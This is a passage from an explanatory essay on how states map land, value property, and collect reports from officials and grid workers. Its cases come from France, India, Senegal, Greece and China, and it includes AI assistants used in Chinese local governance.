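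Roger Kain and Elizabeth Baigent tell the history of the survey in *The Cadastral Map in the Service of the State* (1992). Surveyors had covered about 9,000 communes when Napoleon fell in 1814, and finished mainland France only around 1850. In all, they mapped more than 100 million parcels at a cost of roughly 150 million francs.

By then the earliest maps were forty years old. Clerks entered new owners in the written registers, but the scheme made no provision for redrawing the maps. French law also required parents to divide most of their property among their children, and a field split among three heirs could remain one parcel on the map for generations. A law of 1850 let communes order a new survey if they paid for it, but few did. The state began renewing the maps systematically only in 1930. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott compares a cadastral map to a still photograph of a river's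 current, because parcels and their owners keep changing after the survey.

### What the maps left out

Scott also points out that a parcel's area is a poor guide to what it is worth to a farmer. An Irish smallholder might have described his land as a "farm of one cow", which, unlike acreage, took the quality of the grass into account. A surveyor could partly correct for this by classing the soil, but he had no similar way to account for rights that several people held in the same land.

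To show the difficulty, Scott imagines a village where each family farms its own plots in the main growing season and the village redistributes the plots every few years according to family size. After the harvest, anyone may graze animals on the stubble. A tree belongs to whoever planted it, but passers-by may pick up the fallen fruit. On such land, who owns a parcel depends on the season, but the register has only one column for the owner. Much of France had grazing customs like these. Between 1803 and 1807 officials drafted a rural code that was meant to take account of local custom, but the government never adopted one.

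A land register could in principle list every right to use a piece of land. But a tax office needs only one person to bill, so it has little reason to pay for recording the other rights. The registered owner then has a document to show a court, while neighbours who used to graze their cows on the land have none.

A cadastre can be valuable to people whose rights it records, as the Ming certificates were. In *Cadasters and Economic Growth* (2024), Michelle D'Arcy, Marina Nistotskaya and Ola Olsson compared countries over many centuries and found that those that introduced state cadastres tended to grow faster afterwards. A government able to survey its land was probably better run in other ways too, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth came from the maps.

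### Finding buildings from the air

Software can now do much of the measuring. Engineers train a model on aerial photographs in which people have outlined the roofs or pools, so that it learns to label each pixel of a new photograph. The software then turns the labeled pixels into outlines and lays these over the cadastral map. An outline that matches no entry may be an undeclared building or pool.

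Field boundaries are harder to find, especially on small farms where a plot may be only a few pixels wide. Sherrie Wang, François Waldner and David Lobell trained a model on French fields and then adjusted it with about 10,000 Indian ones in *Unlocking large-scale crop field delineation in smallholder farming systems with transfer learning and weak supervision* (2022). They scored each outline by dividing the area it shared with the true field by the total area the two covered together. The median Indian field scored 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. But a field in a photograph is a stretch of one crop, and its edges don't always match those of a parcel. Two brothers may plough their separate plots as one, and an owner may plant half a plot with wheat and half with mustard.

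France has used the method to look for swimming pools, which raise a home's property tax. *Dysfonctionnements dans la gestion des impôts locaux et leurs conséquences* (Pirès Beaune and Amiel, 2025), a report for the French parliament's finance committee, describes a trial that began in autumn 2021 in nine departments, the country's main administrative areas. The trial found more than 20,000 undeclared pools and brought in €10 million, or about €500 a pool. The tax authority then extended the search to the rest of the country, and in June 2023 it contacted more than 120,000 owners. It has since started looking for other undeclared buildings. The authority expected the system to raise about €40 million in 2024, slightly more than the €35 million it has cost in all. That €40 million is only about a thousandth of the €41 billion that French property taxes raised for local government in 2023.

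More than 60% of the automatic detections are wrong. A blue tarpaulin can look like a pool from above. According to a 2022 press kit from the tax authority, the DGFiP, an official checks the detections before anyone writes to an owner, and the authority first asks the owner to declare the pool. The software's errors therefore mostly waste staff time. If the same error rate applied in 2023 and officials caught every mistake, they had to check at least 300,000 detections to find those 120,000 owners. According to The Connexion's *France's way of tracking undeclared pools is unfair, says report*, France's state auditors complained that the authority did not apply the system uniformly, so an owner's chance of being caught depended on where the pool was.

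### Finding the owner

An aerial photograph can reveal a pool, but the tax office has to look up its owner in the land register. Amiel told the Assemblée nationale that wrongly addressed property tax bills usually go to a home's previous owner, because the office that publishes sales has not yet recorded the latest one. Between 2017 and 2024, an average of about 394,000 bills a year were wrongly addressed, and the resulting refunds averaged €481 million a year. The state can recover some of this money by billing the real owner. In 2024, the average delay in recording a sale fell to an estimated 25 days, and refunds fell to €230 million. Pirès Beaune and Amiel credit the merging of small registry offices, the electronic filing of deeds by notaries and the end of the pandemic for the improvement.

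Photographs also don't show who lives in a house, which matters in France because second homes and empty homes owe extra taxes. In 2023 the tax authority asked owners to report the occupants on a new website. Owners did this for only 77% of properties, and the authority sent out so many wrong bills that it had to cancel or refund €1.4 billion. That was about 35 times what it expected to gain from image detection in 2024.

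India has gone further in making new records from the air. Its SVAMITVA scheme, launched in 2020, maps the inhabited parts of villages, which older land records largely ignored because they were made to tax crops. Around Delhi, officials drew a red line around each settlement, and people still call these areas Lal Dora, or "red thread". *SVAMITVA Scheme*, by the Indian think tank IMPRI, describes the procedure. Workers mark boundaries with limestone powder, and a drone photographs the village. State land officials check the map on foot, and then the owners receive property cards.

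By July 2026 drones had surveyed 330,854 of the 338,722 villages on the government's list, or 98%. But according to The Aarch News' *SVAMITVA Scheme*, the states had prepared cards for only 197,186 villages, about 60% of those surveyed. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) reported that 26.5 million of the 31 million prepared cards had been distributed. Haryana has prepared cards for all of its surveyed villages, which suggests that local administration causes more of the delay elsewhere than the drones do.

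Disputes account for some of the delay. *Govt to issue smart property cards for Lal Dora areas* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that 8,423 of 12,232 surveyed properties in Delhi were free of dispute, so nearly a third were not. Ownership depends on events that can't be seen from above, such as a sale or a will, and on whether the law recognises them. Suppose two brothers inherit a house, and one moves to the city while the other stays. The surveyor will meet the brother who stayed, and the neighbours will truthfully confirm that he lives there. The absent brother's half will be recorded only if somebody tells him about the survey and lets him object.

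This is why a disputed title needs a hearing, in which an official with the authority to decide listens to both sides. Software could find and compare the old deeds faster than a clerk, which might shorten the process considerably. But it cannot supply evidence from a claimant whom nobody has contacted, and the losing brother has to accept the result. Delhi's cards avoid some of the difficulty by naming an "occupant" and any co-occupants.

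Somebody also has to be responsible for errors in the map. Zhang Juzheng made his surveyors sign their sheets. In Madhya Pradesh, the village land officials who register properties, called *patwaris*, asked the state government who would be responsible for errors in the drone survey. Registration was taking four to five months. According to the Free Press Journal's *CM Mohan Yadav Steps In As Patwaris Flag Drone Survey Errors* (2026), the chief minister endorsed a proposal to cut this to one month and wanted the *patwaris* told that they would not get into trouble, since the government had made the decision. This would speed up registration, but it would also remove one reason to check the map carefully.

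The cards have had some effect on borrowing. *SVAMITVA Scheme Maps 3.30 Lakh Villages; Rs 1,713 Cr Loans Disbursed* (2026), a news agency report, counts 11,147 loans worth 17 billion rupees, or about one loan for every 2,900 cards. An assessment by the Indian Institute of Management Ahmedabad found that village councils were collecting more revenue of their own, including property tax. The government says the maps reduce disputes but keeps no figures on disputes before and after the scheme.

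### Putting a value on a house

Once an office has a building and an owner, it needs a value to tax. In Dakar, the capital of Senegal, hardly anyone reports rents or sale prices to the government, so officials used to judge values by eye. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, compared their judgement with a formula during the country's first digital property tax census, between 2021 and 2023. They randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, with about 41,600 properties, into two groups. In one, officials asked occupants about the rent and otherwise used their own judgement. In the other, officials entered 18 features visible from the street, such as the type of cladding, and a formula combined these with the building's area from satellite images. The researchers also tested a simpler formula, which used only the neighbourhood, the built area and the number of floors:

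ln(value) = α + β × ln(built area) + γ × floors + neighbourhood effect

They chose the coefficients by fitting the formula to valuations of 4,916 properties by licensed assessors, whom the government could not afford to send to every house. In one version β was 0.52, so doubling the built area raises the estimated value by about 43%, since 2 to the power of 0.52 is 1.43. The officials' own valuations gave too little weight to size, implying a β of 0.36, or a rise of only 28%.

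The researchers used assessors' valuations of 2,289 properties to measure the errors. The formula with street features had an average error 45% smaller than the officials', and the simple formula's was 56% smaller. The formula with street features did worse than the simple one because officials entered some of the features wrongly, especially the cladding, which had six categories.

Officials' errors also favoured the rich. The law taxes rented property at 8.6% of its annual rental value and applies a lower rate to part of the value of owner-occupied property. For the most expensive fifth of properties, the median official valuation was 23% of the assessors' figure. Their typical tax bill was so low as a result that it came to 1.7% of the true value, compared with 3.8% for the cheapest fifth. The simple formula raised the rate for the top fifth to 6.6%.

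The researchers found little sign that bribery explained the low valuations. When officials valued a cheap house and an expensive one from photographs, with nothing to gain from a low answer, they still put the expensive house at less than a third of its value on average. Few of them had much experience of expensive houses, and those who rented their homes paid, on average, a rent in the bottom 5% of the market. Officials also valued the same house 31% lower when told that its owner was retired.

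Officials' local knowledge did help in valuing the cheapest homes. The formulas typically overvalued the cheapest fifth by nearly a quarter, whereas officials undervalued them by 17%. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that a government worried about overtaxing poor owners could keep officials' judgement for the cheapest fifth and use the simple formula for the rest. A formula also can't account for the peculiarities of a single house. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that an individual inspection could override the tax office's formula, which gives owners something like a hearing on value.

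The experiment's main weakness is that it used assessors' valuations both to build the formulas and to judge them. The results held when different properties were used for each step. Formulas rebuilt from values that residents had reported were still more accurate than the officials' valuations, but no better at taxing expensive homes in proportion to their value. The simple formula also relied on the assessors' count of floors, though a version without building heights gave similar results. In both groups, officials still had to go door to door to find out who owned each property.

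The simple formula raised the total amount billed by 68%, but owners paid only 15% more, and the owners of about three quarters of properties paid nothing.

### The pools around Athens

Greece had a similar gap between finding a tax base and collecting from it. In *Greek Wealth Is Everywhere but Tax Forms* (2010), Suzanne Daley of the *New York Times* reported that only 324 residents of Athens's rich northern suburbs had declared a swimming pool on their tax returns. Tax investigators counted 16,974 pools in satellite photographs of the area. Newspapers soon reported that owners were hiding their pools under camouflage netting, as French peasants had once bricked up their windows to reduce their taxes.

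For every undeclared pool, the tax office still had to identify a taxpayer, issue a bill and collect the money, if necessary through the courts. It was already far behind with this work. In November 2011 the European Commission's task force for Greece estimated that the state was owed about €60 billion in unpaid taxes, about half of it tied up in court cases. The tax office already knew who owed each of those debts and how much, so 16,650 more pool owners would mostly have added to the backlog.

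## Grid management in China

Chinese local governments have trouble keeping up with what happens in their streets, and their main response has been to put more people there. Grid management divides towns and villages into small cells, called grids, and assigns each one workers who report on its residents and help them with everyday problems. A grid worker (*wanggeyuan*, which some scholars translate as "grid member" or "attendant") walks the same few streets every day, so the government can learn of a broken lamp, a new tenant or a quarrel without waiting for someone to come to an office.

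### From Dongcheng to the whole country

Dongcheng, a district in central Beijing, ran the first pilot of grid management in 2004. *The grid management system in contemporary China* (Mittelstaedt, 2021) lists the people assigned to each of the district's 589 grids: a manager, a support manager, a police officer, a supervisor, a Communist Party branch secretary, a judicial worker and a firefighter. The district also gave a code to each of its 168,339 public facilities, from toilets to litter bins. It wanted to settle conflicts at the lowest level possible. Trivial ones were not supposed to leave the grid, and even complicated ones were not supposed to go beyond the street office.

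In 2007, Zhoushan, an island city in Zhejiang province, introduced grids organized around families. Each grid had 100 to 150 families and a team that brought them public services.

National leaders went back and forth between the two models. In 2010 Zhou Yongkang, who ran domestic security, endorsed Beijing's. A year later Xi Jinping, not yet the Party's leader, described the work as mainly about services. The Party adopted grid management as national policy in 2013. In 2015 it made grids part of a crime-prevention network that was to cover key districts by 2020, and in 2017 it added "service" to the official name. Mittelstaedt argues that local officials, unsure what national leaders wanted, copied the hierarchy they already knew, so the grids ended up taking orders from above much like any other office.

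The state news agency Xinhua reported that grids covered 93% of urban and rural communities by the end of 2016. Minxin Pei's *Grid Management* (2021) collects what several provinces reported around 2020.

| Province | Grids | Grid workers | Workers per grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang | 61,000 | 330,000 | 5.4 |
| Jiangsu | 120,000 | nearly 300,000 | 2.5 |
| Shandong | 168,000 | 275,000 | 1.6 |
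| Hebei | nearly 100,000 | 123,000 | 1.2 |
| Guangdong | 140,000 | over 170,000 | 1.2 |

A grid in Jiangsu had about 670 residents on average. The number of workers per grid varies so much partly because the provinces counted different things. Many of these workers are volunteers, part-timers or officials with another full-time job. In Dazhou, a city in Sichuan, only 3% were paid full-timers, and one district of Suzhou mostly gave the title of grid worker to auxiliary police it already employed. The totals therefore exaggerate how many people the system added.

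Much of the relabelling is due to cost. Pei estimates that one full-time worker for every 1,000 people would mean 1.4 million workers. At 3,000 yuan a month each, they would cost 50.4 billion yuan a year, or about 4% of what local governments spent on domestic security. China as a whole could afford that, but the central government set no money aside for it, and a poor county has to pay the wages from its own budget. Hebei paid its grid workers 1,500 yuan a month after deductions, a little over 200 dollars.

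### From the doorstep to a closed ticket

The southern city of Shenzhen has one of the largest full-time forces of grid workers. *Weaving the Net* (Zhao and Douglas-Jones, 2022) reports that the city had 18,000 grids and 16,000 "data workers" in 2020, with 300 to 500 flats in a typical grid. One worker described the job anonymously on a question-and-answer site. Each morning he put on a uniform that looked almost like a police officer's, joined a team meeting, then went round his grid with a mobile device, knocking on doors and asking questions. Most of the work was registering people and housing.

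Shenzhen needs grid management because its population register, like others, misses people who move without telling anyone. In 2019 at least 10 million people in the city were not registered with any government body there. Under its policy to "manage people through housing", the city gives every building a number, and a grid worker records who lives in it. Workers can therefore find migrants who never visit a government office, either at home or through their landlords.

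*激活社会* (Qian Kun, 2025), based on fieldwork in three rural areas between 2022 and 2024, describes how a report is handled. A worker who finds a broken street lamp, for example, photographs it and chooses a code in an app. The codes distinguish "components", such as lamps, roads and bins, from "events", such as disputes and requests for help. The upload creates a ticket on a platform run by the township. The platform sends the ticket, with a deadline, to the village committee or the department in charge of lamps. The ticket closes once they have repaired the lamp and reported back.

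Some events take a shorter route. If a resident asks about a pension rule, the grid worker can answer on the spot and close the ticket herself. A quarrel between neighbours usually goes to the village official who handles mediation. Events can also begin with a complaint to the city hotline, 12345. In many places the hotline has passed complaints down to the grid worker, who has to turn up first even if the matter is someone else's responsibility.

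A grid worker can report a broken lamp and the platform can process the report within minutes, but the lamp stays dark until an electrician comes. Cities judge their systems by how many tickets they close, and the figures look excellent. Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, had handled 7.216 million events by December 2025 and closed 96.51% of them, according to *“十个一”构建善治新格局* (Li Na and Yang Liping, 2025), an article in the city's official newspaper. Such a rate depends heavily on what workers choose to report.

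### One visit, two purposes

In February 2020, at the height of China's first Covid outbreak, Party members from the court in Beiliu, a city in Guangxi, went out to tell residents about the virus. One judge noticed that the grid workers' epidemic records were more detailed than the census and included even some fugitives. Court staff used the records to complete addresses and add missing phone numbers, then hand-delivered 31 summonses that had not reached their recipients. Mittelstaedt opens his study with this case, which he sees as showing the double role of the whole grid system. Residents had given their details to a public health campaign, and the court needed no new power to use them, only the help of the workers who had collected them.

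In other cases the same act is both a service and a precaution. An elderly man in Nanjing, Mr Ji, could hardly afford treatment for his mentally ill son and told his grid worker that the son might hurt the neighbours. The worker checked the story, spoke to community leaders and brought in colleagues who dealt with legal and security matters. Together they found a hospital that would treat the son fairly cheaply, which gave the father the help he had asked for and removed someone the officials regarded as a risk.

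Some local rules require grid workers to monitor people they may sincerely want to help. In 2019, Chonggang, a township in the Ningxia region, issued rules that required each grid worker to visit at least ten households a week. She also had to make weekly visits to drug users, people serving sentences outside prison, followers of banned religious groups, and petitioners, who take their complaints to higher authorities. She had to see "key petitioners" every day. She faced a penalty if her poor work led to a collective petition or a protest.

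Grid workers' duties and performance scores also favour gathering information over helping residents. Jianyang, a city in Sichuan, gave its grid workers 135 tasks in 2018. Of these, 83 were about spotting and reporting hazards, 25 about collecting basic information, 18 about publicity and 9 about looking into disputes. None was simply to provide a service. Ziyan, a township in Shanxi, scored its workers out of 100, with 80 points for information and statistics and 10 for residents' opinion of the worker. There are exceptions, such as Shuangluo in Sichuan, where residents' awareness and satisfaction counted for 40 points.

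Residents do not always object to being watched over. *Grid Managers, the Moral Logic of Guan, and State–Society Dynamics in China*, an essay in the Made in China Journal, examines the word *guan*, which can mean to control or to take care of. During the pandemic, people complained online about grid workers who did too much *guan*, and also about those who did none. In February 2020 a resident of Wuhan blamed a grid worker for a father's death. The father suspected he had Covid and asked for help but received none, then left home to avoid infecting his family and killed himself. The essay argues that such complaints appeal to people's belief that the state has promised to protect them, and that grid workers, who are contract staff and close at hand, take the blame when that protection fails. Its evidence is mainly online posts, which show how people argue with the state better than they show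 how many accept control in return for protection.

### Forms without powers

Xie Junyan looks after more than 500 households in Yibin, Sichuan. She told Li Kaixuan of the People's Daily (2026, *减少任务摊派，让网格员轻装上阵*) that several departments had asked her for data on "left-behind" children, whose parents work in other cities, each in its own format. At busy times she switched between seven or eight computer systems. Residents said they hardly saw her any more.

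Her colleague Wen Tao complained that the 12345 hotline sent him to people who were angry about illegal building work or broken facilities, though he had no authority to order a repair. He could only explain, calm people down and pass the message on. When construction of a new shopping street cut off gas and water to nearby homes and then overran, residents could not understand why their repeated reports achieved nothing.

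This weakness is partly legal. Grid workers are contractors, and no national law defines their powers or their relationship to other agencies. Pei notes that residents often resist when grid workers try to come in to collect information or enforce a rule. In *“万能”网格员成了“全能兜底者”* (Tian, Gong and Zhang, 2026), a report for the magazine Banyuetan, grid workers describe residents who take electric bikes upstairs, a fire risk that the responsible departments have not managed to stop either. The workers repeatedly go back to persuade the same people. The reporters found that tasks from departments took up most of the workers' time.

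In 2026 Yibin's counties and districts began to limit the work that departments could assign to grid workers. Jiang'an county listed ten kinds of work that belong to the grid. A department that wants anything else done must apply, and if the county agrees, the department has to supply authority, money and training. Cuiping district banned the hotline from sending complaints directly to grid workers. Wen says that when neighbours argued about the safety of a new lift after these changes, officials from the housing, police and fire services came to the building themselves. This account appeared in the Party's own newspaper, which has more reason to praise a reform than to describe the problems that led to it, so its description of those problems is more reliable than its description of the results.

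Rural grid workers have almost the opposite problem, with too little to report. Qian studied a village in eastern China, which he calls Fengcun, with 4,507 people and five grids. The township required each grid worker to file at least 25 tickets and make five home visits a month. One worker told him that fewer than five matters a month really needed reporting in his grid, and about a dozen in the whole village. The five workers had to file 125 tickets between them, and they made up the remaining nine-tenths or so by photographing litter on the road and clutter outside people's doors. Pei likewise puts the share of trivial or useless reports in the countryside at 90%.

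Qian concludes that rural grids have become detached, formalistic and inefficient. They are detached because the system was built for cities, and many villages have lost their young people to the cities and have few events left to report. They are formalistic because workers file tickets with no real content to meet a quota. They are inefficient because of the offices above them. The head of one township's command centre told Qian that he had the same rank as the heads of the other departments and could not give them orders through the platform, so he talked to them in person.

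The transport department was willing to repair damaged roads, but it first needed approval for a budget and a project, and the platform allowed only 30 working days to close a ticket. Staff therefore stopped entering road damage and phoned the department instead. An official in the provincial capital who looked at this township's data would see many reports of litter but none of damaged roads.

Qian's two critical cases come from prosperous areas that ran the system strictly, and he warns that eastern towns with many migrants, some with more than 800,000 residents, are different. Shenzhen's workers do not have to invent things to report, but where little happens, a quota fills the database with entries that contain little information about the village.

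### Assistants in the chat group

Shangcheng, a district of Hangzhou, introduced two AI assistants in March 2025, both named Shang Xiaozhi. They run on a language model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models others can download and run. The "AI grid steward" answers residents in the neighbourhood's group on WeChat, the country's main messaging app, while the "AI veteran social worker" advises staff. *从“治理”迈向“智理”* (Zhang Wenli, 2025) describes both in use. An elderly resident, Mr Liu, asked how to apply online for a senior citizen's card and received a list of documents and a phone number within seconds. When a grid worker asked what to do about a leaking flat, the assistant told him to have a professional find the cause, take the evidence to the property manager, try mediation, then go to the responsible department, and turn to the courts only as a last resort.

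The district had loaded more than 5,000 policy documents from every level of government into the system, along with examples of good social work, so that the answers would fit local rules. New recruits used to learn these things from older colleagues but can now look them up, which matters in a job with high turnover. Workers still have to visit buildings in person to investigate problems such as water leaks.

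By 2026 officials were calling such programs "AI grid workers". In Xinyang, a city in Henan, they belong to more than 10,000 WeChat groups that serve 1.585 million people. *为每个网格配一个不下班的管家* (Lu Song and Li Ziyao, 2026) gives totals up to August of over 110,000 questions answered, 2,264 reports of possible problems and 1,025 complaints. In one example, a woman who wanted to open a coffee shop asked which licences she needed. The program replied at once, and a human grid worker soon sent her the address of the office.

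These numbers come to only about 11 questions per group. Even if a grid worker had needed ten minutes for each, the program would have saved less than two hours per group in all the time it had been running. Round-the-clock answers are useful to residents, and some people may ask a program things they would not bother a person with. But answering questions never took up most of a grid worker's week.

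Xinyang also uses AI to process the workers' reports. A worker uploads a photograph and a few words, a model classifies the event, and an algorithm sends the report to the department responsible. To make this possible, the city first linked 27 information systems from 15 departments. The system saves workers from looking up the right code and removes the delay while a clerk reads the ticket. Faster routing would not help with the roads in Qian's township, where the ticket reached the right department and then waited for a budget.

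A language model could probably save grid workers the most time on forms. Xie's data on left-behind children hardly differed between departments, and a model can copy one record into five formats in seconds. But this could make it even easier for each department to ask for forms. A model can also write 25 plausible tickets a month about litter, which would make a ticket quota an even worse measure of a worker's effort.

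Government AI agents are programs that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025), by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and Peking University, describes them as at an early stage, with many scattered trials and little use at scale. Local governments intend to continue. Zhengzhou's regulation on grid services, for example, which Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed in November, has a section on building AI agents and requires local governments to budget for the grids. *China harnesses AI to improve grassroots governance* (2026), published by People's Daily Online in August, reports on an agent that developers built with a Shanghai subdistrict. It answers spoken questions and includes maps of local services.

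### The time saved in Cao county

The largest reported savings come from mediation. Cao county in Shandong has 1.7 million people, and its dispute centre receives more than 25,000 cases a year with a staff of 72, or 352 cases each. In 2025 the county and Peking University's urban governance institute began using a system called UGGPT at the centre. It drafts a proposal for every dispute, drawing on laws and local rules, and sends it to the mediator's phone. Residents can also use it to look for a solution themselves. *北京大学城市治理研究院发布城市治理大模型UGGPT* (Huanqiu, 2026) reports that after a year the average dispute took 48.6% less time, the rate of successful resolution had risen by 40.9%, and satisfaction had risen by 24.7 percentage points to 99.7%.

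If each member of staff works 2,000 hours a year, all of it on disputes, a caseload of 352 allows about 5.7 hours per case. A 48.6% cut would reduce that to 2.9 hours, and the same caseload would take 1,028 hours a year. This would free 972 hours per person, which across all 72 staff equals the working time of about 35 people. If the centre used that time for more cases, each person could handle 685 a year and the centre about 49,000, nearly twice as many as before.

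This is an upper estimate. If staff spend only half their hours on disputes and the rest on meetings and reports, the saving equals 17 or 18 people. It could be smaller if "time per dispute" means the days between a complaint and its settlement, since cutting a case's wait in a queue from six days to three frees no staff. The figures also come from the two bodies that built the system, and there is no similar county for comparison. If the 40.9% is a relative increase, the centre used to resolve at most 71% of its cases, since a rate cannot exceed 100%. Some of the gain may have come from the attention a pilot project attracts.

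Even so, a large time saving is plausible here because, unlike with broken roads, the mediator who looks up the law and drafts a proposal also settles the case. She can spend the hours the software saves on settling more cases. But if listening to both sides takes two of the original 5.7 hours, software that did everything else instantly would let the centre handle at most a little under three times as many cases. To handle more than that, the centre would have to hold shorter conversations or hire more mediators.

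Some of those conversations could move to a phone, and many simple disputes probably will. Someone still has to visit to inspect a leak or an unsafe lift, deliver a summons in person, or find a new tenant who has told nobody about moving in. A photograph can confirm that a lamp is working again, but someone has to go there to take it.

A visit is also the only way to find people who would never ask for help, such as an old man who needs somebody else to top up his phone and is unlikely to type a question to an assistant in a chat group. In the third of Qian's rural areas, the local government set no ticket quota and its platform did not send out tasks. Grid workers recorded basic information, explained policies and called on people when they saw fit. Qiaoqiao, who became a grid worker there in 2016 at 26, found that most of the residents in her grid were old and on their own. She topped up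 their phones, paid their electricity bills, changed light bulbs and went with them to the doctor. In 2019 she set up a volunteer group, which grew to 103 members in a village of 2,059. Qian concedes that her personality had a lot to do with it. She told him that many of the jobs took two or three minutes and that the important thing was to go and look for them.

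## False reports from inside the state

The grid workers in Fengcun who photographed litter to fill a quota did little harm, but officials at every level of government have a similar motive. Their superiors judge them partly by figures the officials supply themselves, so the person who knows most about a county's harvest, births or growth often has a career that depends on the number. Even if a village records a figure correctly, officials can falsify it before it reaches the capital.

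Demanding more reports can lead to more false ones. Suppose a ministry can check 100 reports a month, and a check always exposes a lie. A county head who inflates a figure gains the equivalent of one month's salary but loses twenty months' salary if caught. When the counties send in 1,000 reports a month, the ministry checks one in ten. A lie then costs him two months' salary on average, so he does better to tell the truth. If the ministry starts demanding 10,000 reports a month, it can check only one in a hundred. The average cost of a lie falls to a fifth of a month's salary, which is less than he gains by lying.

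Officials may report too much or too little, depending on how their superiors use the figure. They tend to exaggerate achievements and understate anything that determines how much they owe.

### Households the Tang court never heard about

Officials of China's Tang dynasty (618–907) understated the population. Yen Keng-wang's *A Comparision of Household Register Figures with the Actual Numbers* (1996) examines a gazetteer from the Yuanhe reign (806–820) that lists how many households each prefecture reported to the court. Its figures are sometimes only 10 or 20% of those in other sources. If the gazetteer's figures were right, some military commands would have had several times as many soldiers as households, which Yen thinks impossible. The grain quotas for good and bad years also imply a much larger population.

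According to Yen, prefectural registers listed far more households than officials reported to the court. The likely motive was money. A prefect with 50,000 households on his books who reported 10,000 could tax all of them and account to the court for only a fifth. The court was in a poor position to object because the An Lushan rebellion of 755–763 had weakened its hold on the provinces.

Deng, who defends the imperial counts, argues that false figures could not have lasted long. Officials cross-checked population returns through separate taxes on individuals, households and land, and when Mao Zedong's officials invented statistics in the late 1950s, the deception lasted barely two years. But Mao's officials were exaggerating, and a province that claims a record harvest soon has to hand over grain it does not have. Understatement can last much longer, because a prefecture that hides households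 just receives a smaller tax demand.

### The harvest of 1958

Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to industrialise China and overtake Britain within fifteen years. He promoted leaders who backed him, and several who urged caution lost their posts. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how officials then competed to report the highest yields. On 8 June, officials of a commune in Henan reported a wheat yield of 2,015 *jin* per *mu*, or about 15 tonnes per hectare. By late September, officials in Qinghai were claiming more than four times as much. A report from Guangdong put one rice yield at 60,437 *jin* per *mu*, or about 450 tonnes per hectare. Chinese rice farmers today average around seven tonnes per hectare.

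All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues have figures overstated their grain output that year. Jilin exaggerated least, by 13.4%. Sichuan reported twice its real harvest, and Shandong about four times.

Chinese leaders knew that their subordinates exaggerated. In November 1958 the vice premier in charge of agriculture, Tan Zhenlin, told Mao that the harvest would be 425 million tonnes after allowing for inflated reports, and 375 million at worst. Later recalculation put it at 200 million.

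In a 1993 model by the economist Canice Prendergast, a supervisor who understands why subordinates tell him what he wants to hear can allow for it, so his decisions are not systematically biased. Fan and colleagues think Mao failed to do this because he wanted to believe the reports. But even a sceptic would have had trouble, because the provinces exaggerated by different amounts. Halving every report would have given the right figure for Sichuan, but twice the true harvest for Shandong and only 57% of it for Jilin.

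The Chinese government first reported a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, then cut the figure to 250 million. *Communes and the Agricultural Crisis in China*, a 1962 study by economists outside the country, estimated 210 million, much closer to the later figure of about 200 million than anything Beijing had published. The study underestimated how far output fell afterwards. It put the 1960 harvest at 185 million tonnes, but if output dropped by 15% in each of the two years after 1958, as Fan and colleagues report, it was about 145 million.

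The government believed that China had too much grain, so it cut the area sown with grain from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. Output fell by 15% that year, yet the state took more grain from the peasants than before. Net grain exports reached 4.16 million tonnes, the most in any year of the 1950s or 1960s. About four million people died of hunger in 1959 and ten million in 1960.

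### Who knew about the famine

Fan and colleagues inferred what each level of government knew from what it did with grain. Beijing decided how much to ship out of each province. Provincial officials decided how much of the grain they collected to sell back to hungry villages, and from 1958 Beijing no longer saw the resale figures. By 1959, the provinces with the worst famine were already selling more back, but Beijing did not favour them in its own shipments until 1961. The researchers conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine well before the central government did.

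This test shows what Beijing did more clearly than what it knew, but the leaders had some warning. Some local officials reported shortages in 1959. The central government told them to find their own solutions, and months later they replied that the problem was under control. That year the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao about the false yields and lost his post, which made it dangerous for anyone else to warn the leaders.

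Meng, Qian and Yared, in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, put more weight on the system for collecting grain. They calculate that China produced almost three times as much food in 1959 as its people needed to survive, and that more people died in regions that produced more per head. They argue that central planners could not easily gather new information and adjust to it. Fan and colleagues reply that the planners had adjusted before, for instance by cutting Hubei's deliveries from 1.95 million to 1.5 million tonnes after the floods of 1954. The two explanations overlap a good deal, since in both Beijing collected grain on the basis of wrong figures.

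By 1959 the government had eliminated almost every source of information it could have used to check its officials' reports. It had abolished private grain markets, so shortages could not push up prices, and newspapers were reporting record harvests. Xue Muqiao, head of the national statistics bureau, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their local leaders and keep the real figures in case Beijing asked for them. Mao eventually sent his bodyguards to their home villages to see conditions there, and in early 1961 Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in his native Hunan. The government then imported grain and collected less from the villages. Famine deaths fell to about two million that year, although villages kept even less food per person than they had in 1960.

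### Children who appeared later

China's one-child policy, which began in 1979, again gave officials a reason to undercount. Higher authorities set birth quotas, and township leaders were less likely to be promoted if their township exceeded its quota. Parents faced fines, so they and the officials both gained by leaving a child off the register. In 1996 a farmer in northern Shaanxi introduced his middle daughter to two visiting researchers as the "non-existent one". He had registered his eldest daughter and then registered his son as his second child, which the rules allowed because his first was a girl.

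Some of China's "missing girls" were alive but unregistered. About 105 boys are normally born for every 100 girls, but China's 2010 census recorded 118. Some parents also aborted female foetuses, and some killed or neglected baby girls. The researchers Yaojiang Shi and John James Kennedy looked for unregistered girls by following people born in the same year from one census to the next. Such a group should shrink as its members die, but the 2010 census counted 4.8 million more people born in 1990 than the 1990 census had. Women outnumbered men among the additions by more than 900,000. Many families had probably registered a daughter only when she needed papers for secondary school or marriage.

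Shi and Kennedy estimated that 11 million of about 15 million missing girls, nearly three-quarters, had gone unreported. New Security Beat, a blog on population and security, notes that this departs from earlier research. The estimate assumes that 550,000 hidden girls would turn up from each year's births between 1990 and 2010, but most of those girls were still children in 2010, so nobody could yet know whether they would. Yong Cai and William Lavely had earlier estimated that about a third of the girls missing from the births of 1980 to 2000 were alive and unregistered. Even that smaller share amounts to 4.3 million people whom parents and local officials had kept out of the count.

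### Checking growth from space

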